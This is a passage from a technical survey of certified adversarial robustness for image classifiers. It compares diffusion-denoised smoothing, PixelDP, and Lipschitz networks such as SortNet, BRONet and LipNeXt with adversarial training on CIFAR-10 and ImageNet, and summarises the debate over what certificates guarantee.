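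Training the base classifier on noisy images limits its accuracy. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the same certificate applies.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Each step of such a model handles a different level of noise. At each level, the model expects a picture multiplied by √a plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step. To use the model for smoothing, Carlini and colleagues find the step at which

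$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

If σ is 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8, so they multiply the noisy picture by √0.8, or about 0.89, before passing it to the model.

The diffusion model runs only once per noisy copy, instead of through its full sequence of steps. The full process adds new noise at each step and tends to produce sharp details that were not in the original picture. A single step gives a blurrier picture that the classifier labels correctly more often. A newer step-by-step method that adds no noise was more accurate still, but it took 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy, which would make certification far slower.

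On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, this approach certified 63.0% of test images using an existing diffusion model and an existing vision transformer pre-trained on a large collection of ImageNet images. Fine-tuning the transformer on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 65.5%, with 91.2% clean accuracy. A fine-tuned WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.8% with both the classifier and the denoiser trained only on CIFAR-10.

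On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 images at the same radius, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method they list. Their method did worse at large radii, certifying 13.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. They suggest this is because the denoiser generates content from the wrong class when the noise is very strong. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy without fine-tuning fell from 88.1% at σ = 0.25 to 49.5% at σ = 1.0.

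The larger models also make certification slow. Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 copies of one image took about two minutes. At that speed, certifying the whole test set at one noise level would take about 14 days on a single graphics processor.

### Results since 2023

Later work has improved certified accuracy mostly at larger radii. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined diffusion denoising with a second, local round of smoothing. They reported 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.5. They gave the previous best as 36.0%, although Carlini and colleagues had listed an earlier method at 39.8%.

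Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, combined adversarial training with diffusion denoising. A denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so its output differs slightly from a real photograph, and the difference grows with the noise. They search for the random noise that makes the denoised result hardest to classify, leaving the picture itself unchanged, and then fine-tune the classifier on those results. One attack step was enough for most of their experiments.

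The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a 110-layer residual network as the classifier. The first row is for the same type of classifier fine-tuned on random noise.

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | At L2 0.5 | At L2 0.75 | At L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 72.8% to 79.0% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial noise | 75.2% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Adversarial noise added about 4 to 6 points. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' best result is still higher, at 65.5%, but they used a much larger classifier. At a radius of 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6%, well above Carlini and colleagues' 36.4%. These results come from 500 test images and have a margin of error of about 4 points. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 74% at a radius of 0.5, but they tested only 100 images, so this is not clear evidence of an improvement on Carlini and colleagues'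 71.1%.

Two 2026 papers propose ways to reduce the number of predictions. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions once to give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Such guarantees usually assume that new pictures resemble the ones used for calibration, which direct sampling does not require. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* uses a linear approximation of the network around each picture to calculate the effect of the noise. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification.

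### Noise inside a vision transformer

Noise can also be added inside the network. PixelDP, the method behind the first certified ImageNet classifier, adds it after an early layer. Its certificate comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much small changes to the input can affect a random output. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts PixelDP to a small vision transformer.

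The certificate requires a limit on how much a change to the picture can grow before the noise is added. Yan and colleagues therefore added the noise directly after the first layer and rescaled that layer's weights after every update. This layer turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. When they added the noise after the first attention block instead, accuracy did not fall at any noise level, but they had no such limit, so they could not certify anything.

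They then trained two versions on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, except that one used adversarial training with an L2 PGD attack. Adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 45.04% to 53.34% at a radius of 0.05, and from 32.67% to 43.37% at 0.10. It also helped on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, by about 3 to 6 points at most of the radii tested. Each setting had only one training run, but the gains on CIFAR-10 are large and accuracy improved on all three datasets.

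A longer training schedule without attacks did even better, with 57.66% and 45.27% at the two radii. Yan and colleagues point out that adversarial training would have looked harmful if compared only with this network. Only the comparison with the network trained under matching settings isolates the effect of the attack.

At a radius of 0.20, none of these CIFAR-10 networks had any certified accuracy. This probably reflects a limit of the certificate, because the adversarially trained version still reached 41.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5. A network with adversarial training but no noise scored 52.26% in the same test but had no certificate.

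Adding noise to the image itself gives much stronger L2 certificates. Yan and colleagues compared standard smoothing with a version of PixelDP that uses a different noise distribution. Both were about 81% accurate, but at a radius of 0.05 standard smoothing certified 75.75% of images and PixelDP 51.65%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that adversarial training helps noise-based certificates than that PixelDP is a competitive defence.

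### Smoothing and adversarial training at L2 0.5

CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5 allows the most direct comparison between smoothing and adversarial training, because researchers report results for both in that setting and no conversion between norms is needed. The figures for adversarially trained networks come from the RobustBench results published by Croce and colleagues. The year given for each method is the year it appeared.

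| Network | Evidence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training, 2023 | AutoAttack | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training, 2023 | AutoAttack | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training, 2019 | AutoAttack | 89.05% | 66.44% |
| Denoiser and vision transformer, 2022 | Certified | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| Denoiser and WideResNet-28-10, 2022 | Certified | 85.9% | 63.8% |
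| SmoothAdv with extra data, 2019 | Certified | 80.1% | 63.4% |

The best adversarially trained network is 19.5 points above the best certified one in the table. *VanillaBench* reports an average of 76.36% under AutoAttack for the 20 defended networks on this leaderboard. Even the lowest has 66.09%, slightly above the best certified figure. The certificates therefore don't prove that a smoothed classifier is more robust than any of these networks. The weakest networks could still be less robust than the smoothed classifiers, because a stronger attack would only have to lower their accuracy by about a point.

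Network size explains less of this gap than of the one at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, where deterministic verifiers needed small networks. Here, the vision transformer has 87 million weights and its denoiser has another 50 million.

The two recent WideResNet-28-10 networks are more closely comparable because they share a classifier design and both benefit from diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, one for generating training images and the other for denoising. The gap between them is 19.9 points, about 9 of which are already present in clean accuracy because the smoothed classifier has to recognise images through heavy noise.

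The other 11 points or so have two possible causes. The smoothed classifier may be less robust on the pictures it gets right, or it may be robust on many pictures where the vote share is too low to prove it. An attack on the smoothed classifier would help to separate these causes by giving an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but it would have to average over many noise samples at each step. In Salman and colleagues' tests, their attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network when it used one noise sample, and it kept improving noticeably until it used about 128.

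## Lipschitz networks and the value of a certificate

Lipschitz networks limit how fast their output can change as the input changes, so a deterministic certificate takes one prediction, while randomised smoothing needs thousands of predictions on noisy copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks have certified more images than ReLU networks trained with interval bounds at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but fewer at 2/255.

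### A certificate from the margin

A network f is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Under the L2 norm, this means

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Let the margin M be the gap between the two highest class scores. An attacker has to close this gap to change the answer. The shortest change in the scores that closes it lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, and its length is √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. The scores move at most L times as far as the picture, so no change to the picture shorter than

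$$R=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the answer.

Suppose L is 1 and a network scores a picture of a horse 1.2 for "horse", 0.9 for "dog" and less for every other class. The margin is 0.3 and R is about 0.21, or 54/255, so the picture is certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase R, because L would also be ten times as large. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) built the condition into training. For a target radius c, the method adds √2cL to every score except the correct one before computing the loss, so the network has to learn a margin of at least that size.

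Finding the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard for a general network, but multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound. Errors multiply too, so if the estimate for each of 20 layers is 20% too high, the bound for the whole network is about 38 times too high and the certified radius about 38 times too small. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so that each layer's constant is exactly 1. They also replace ReLUs, which discard negative values, with units such as MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and keeps them all.

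After training, certifying an image takes one forward pass and a subtraction to find the margin, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier has to search through combinations of unstable units for every image. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that certifying its network on the CIFAR-10 test set took 8 seconds, compared with about 100,000 seconds (28 hours) for an earlier ReLU method with an exact solver. However, the margin check is incomplete, and running it for longer cannot settle an undecided image.

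### SortNet and the L-infinity norm

Under the L-infinity norm, a change of size ε can move each score by at most Lε. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink by at most 2Lε, so a gap of M between the top two scores gives a certified radius of M/(2L).

The certificate is as simple under L-infinity as under L2, but ordinary layers are much worse at producing large margins. A unit has an L-infinity constant of at most 1 only if the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. Suppose a network has to distinguish an all-black picture of 100 pixels from pictures with at least one white pixel. A white pixel differs from a black one by 1, so a certified radius of 0.5 is possible in principle. But a unit that treats all pixels alike gives each a weight of 0.01, so its output rises by only 0.01 when one pixel turns white. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a family of tasks like this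 one, with d inputs, no network of such layers can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on the whole dataset, or 0.005 here, regardless of its depth or activation function.

A unit that outputs its largest input avoids the problem, because its output rises by 1 when any pixel turns white. Zhang and colleagues extended this idea in SortNet. Each SortNet unit adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. If ρ is 0.5 and the sorted values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.60.

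Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues instead drop each input at random with probability ρ and take the largest one left, or 0 if none is left. The average result over the random choices equals the weighted sum.

Melis and colleagues list SortNet alongside ReLU methods, including their own, AD-CERT. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU methods in every row below.

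| Dataset and radius | SortNet: clean | SortNet: certified | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% | 93.40% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than the best ReLU network's in the list. It is also higher than AD-CERT's 36.69% under AutoAttack, so SortNet is more robust than AD-CERT on these test images, and no future attack can change that. SortNet's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack is 41.50%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about a point. The well-trained PGD version of CNN7 is only slightly higher, at 42.55% under AutoAttack.

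At 2/255, SortNet is 8 points behind AD-CERT in certified accuracy, mainly because it classifies fewer unaltered pictures correctly. SortNet certifies 84% of the pictures it classifies correctly, and AD-CERT certifies 82%. SortNet's accuracy on unaltered pictures is probably lower because its design restricts it at every radius, whereas a ReLU network trained for a small radius can keep many of its unstable units. SortNet also has no convolutional layers, which may explain its poor result on TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding them in future work.

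### Larger networks under the L2 norm

Under L2, ordinary layers work much better, and recent progress has come from making orthogonal layers cheaper to compute. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built BRONet mostly from reflections. For any matrix V with independent columns, the matrix

$$W=I-2V(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1}V^{\mathsf T}$$

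reverses the part of a vector that lies along V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. The formula is exact. Some earlier methods compute orthogonal layers by repeated approximation, and Lai and colleagues warn that the result can have a constant above 1, which would invalidate the certificates. BRONet's training loss also puts less weight on pictures that already have large margins, because a Lipschitz network cannot enlarge every margin at once.

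Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed convolutions altogether in *LipNeXt*. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges can preserve the length of every input only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Training updates these matrices by small rotations, which keep them very nearly orthogonal, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. These operations need little enough computation to allow networks with up to two billion weights.

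The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the three usual L2 radii.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
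| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Increasing network size mostly improves clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius. Without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies fewer images at a radius of 108/255 than the 64-million-parameter version. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to robust overfitting. With generated images, doubling the size to 512 million parameters raises clean accuracy by 4.5 points but certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.9.

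These radii are small. Adversarial training usually uses an L2 radius of 0.5, whereas 36/255 is about 0.14 and even 108/255 is only 0.42. The best adversarially trained network had 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5, which is higher than LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 0.14. Smoothing also did better than LipNeXt at larger radii, certifying 65.5% of images at 0.5 against 55.8% at 0.42, but its certificates are probabilistic and its classifier was pre-trained on ImageNet.

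L2 certificates also guarantee very little under the L-infinity norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate at radius 36/255 allows every colour value to change at once by at most 0.65 levels on the 0–255 scale. When Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet with L-infinity changes, its accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255.

They also ran AutoAttack under L2 on a smaller BRONet with 37 million weights.

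| L2 radius | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The gap grows from 6 points to 22, whereas it is less than a point for AD-CERT at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples, but the certificate is probably also loose. It assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate, in the worst direction, all the way to the edge of the ball, which becomes less realistic as the ball grows. A tighter verifier might certify many more pictures for the same network.

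On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet, which has 86 million weights, certified 3.6 points less when trained without generated images, but only half a point less when trained with them. A second LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4%, while Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% with smoothing in 2019. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing its depth from 64 to 128 layers made no difference.

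### Generated data for certified networks

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, tested whether the generated images that had improved adversarial training would also improve deterministic certificates. On CIFAR-10, they trained two Lipschitz designs, SortNet and its predecessor, the L-infinity distance net, for L-infinity changes of 8/255, and two others, LOT and GloroNet, for L2 changes of 36/255. They varied the number of generated images from 50,000 to 10 million. Each pass through the data used 70% generated and 30% real images.

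All four designs improved with generated images. SortNet reached 41.78% certified accuracy, 1.39 points above its published result, and LOT reached 69.05%, 3.95 points above the best earlier result for any method. Altstidl and colleagues trained many networks for longer than the original researchers had, so their own control runs are a more informative comparison than the published results. For the largest LOT, with the same number of training passes, generated images raised certified accuracy from 64.39% to 69.05%. The best SortNet without generated images reached 39.72%, about 2 points less than the best with them.

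Adding generated images also changed SortNet's best setting of ρ from 0.85 to 0, where each unit uses only its largest value. Randomly dropping inputs helps prevent overfitting, and the extra images seem to have made this unnecessary.

The gains mostly levelled off at about one million generated images, regardless of network size, but in adversarial training larger networks have benefited from many more. Short training probably doesn't explain the plateau, because LOT drew about 21 million generated images over its 600 passes, enough to use each of the 10 million about twice.

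The generalisation gap, the difference between clean accuracy on training and test images, offers a better explanation. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose most where generated images narrowed this gap most. A Lipschitz network has limited capacity to fit its training images, so little of its gap may remain after the first million generated images. Adversarially trained networks can have a much larger gap, as the 2017 CIFAR-10 network did under attack.

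LipNeXt's later gains suggest that the plateau is partly due to the designs tested in 2024. With generated images, doubling its weights from 256 million to 512 million still added 2.5 points at 36/255. The outlook for ReLU networks is less clear. Altstidl and colleagues also tried generated images with a bound-propagation method by De Palma and colleagues, which then performed much worse. They describe this as an initial result, so the cause may be the training settings more than the method.

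### The case against certificates

Researchers disagree about how much security a certificate provides. In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified defences may currently offer more "security theater" than security.

Their main objection is that a certified radius guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same within that distance, whether the answer is right or wrong. An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate too, although researchers often describe the radius as a distance within which there are no adversarial examples. Even a classifier that gives every picture the same answer with the same confidence would have a certificate everywhere. Researchers can check answers against test labels, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

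Cullen and colleagues raise several other problems:

- A certificate for one norm can leave an attacker free to use another, or to rotate the picture.
- Certified radii are often so small that changes too faint to see still lie outside them.
- An attacker who knows the certified radius knows where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see certificates.
- People who hear that a system has a guarantee may neglect other precautions.

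They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect users to overestimate it. Their proposals include comparing how much computation different kinds of certificate require, testing on data closer to real uses, and developing open, carefully checked code.

### The case for certificates

Mangal, Leino and colleagues argued in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that certification has practical value. Several of them develop Lipschitz networks, and Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson later built LipNeXt.

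Like Carlini and colleagues in 2019, they regard resistance to small changes, as measured by a norm, as a minimum requirement. A proof needs a precise definition of the allowed changes, and nobody has one for "pictures that mean the same thing". Using a second network to judge similarity would only give the attacker another network to fool. Norm balls can also be a starting point for other threat models; for rotations, a researcher can bound the angle instead of the change in pixel values.

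Mangal and colleagues also argue that certificates end the contest between attackers and defenders within the stated threat model. Apart from sampling error, certified accuracy on test pictures is a lower bound on accuracy for new pictures from the same source under any allowed attack. With 10,000 test pictures not used for tuning, a standard inequality limits this error to about 1.2 points with 95% confidence. The argument assumes that the true label is the same throughout each ball, which is doubtful at 8/255, where some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

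After deployment, the system can run the check on every picture it receives and withhold its answer when the check fails. If an attacker changed the picture by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the received picture. If the answer is also constant for all pictures within that distance, the system would have given the original the same answer.

This and Cullen and colleagues' point that adversarial examples can have certificates can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose pictures lie on a line, with the boundary between two classes at 0, and a picture starts at −0.10. An attacker who can move it by at most 0.14 can reach 0.04, where the certified radius is only 0.04, so the picture fails a check that requires a radius of 0.14. An attacker who ignores the limit can move it to 0.40, where the certified radius is 0.40 and the wrong answer passes. Cullen and colleagues agree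 that the answer stays constant against an attacker known to respect the limit, but the dispute is over whether a real system can count on such a limit.

Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz networks especially suitable for these live checks because smoothing and most other methods are too slow. They cite verifiers that took up to five minutes per image on a small adversarially trained network and still did not finish on some images.

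An attacker can also try to make the check fail, as Mangal and colleagues note. With a Lipschitz network, a change of 36/255 can reduce the certified radius by up to 36/255, so only pictures originally certified at 72/255 are sure to pass. BRONet trained without generated images has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at 36/255, but a correct answer that passes the check under attack is guaranteed for 57.2% of test pictures.

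Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and certification need not conflict. If pictures from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Klas Leino showed in 2023 that one such classifier also has a Lipschitz certificate that gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Mangal and colleagues concede that this classifier may not be practical to learn, and that it may need a much larger network than one that is robust but hard to certify.

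### Objections that also apply to adversarial training

Most of Cullen and colleagues' objections apply equally to adversarial training. It too usually targets one norm and a small radius, and researchers mostly test it on the same few datasets. An adversarially trained network also does not indicate whether a picture has been altered or whether its answer is right. Users can misread high accuracy under AutoAttack as a guarantee of security, and a stronger attack may also lower that figure.

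The objection to the word "guarantee" and the concern about helping attackers apply only to certificates. Certified accuracy already allows for an attacker who knows everything about the network, so knowing the radius can't help them find an attack within it. It could only make larger changes, or attacks on uncertified pictures, easier to find. Hiding a Lipschitz network's certificates would also achieve little against an attacker who has its weights, since they can calculate the radius from two scores and the constant L.
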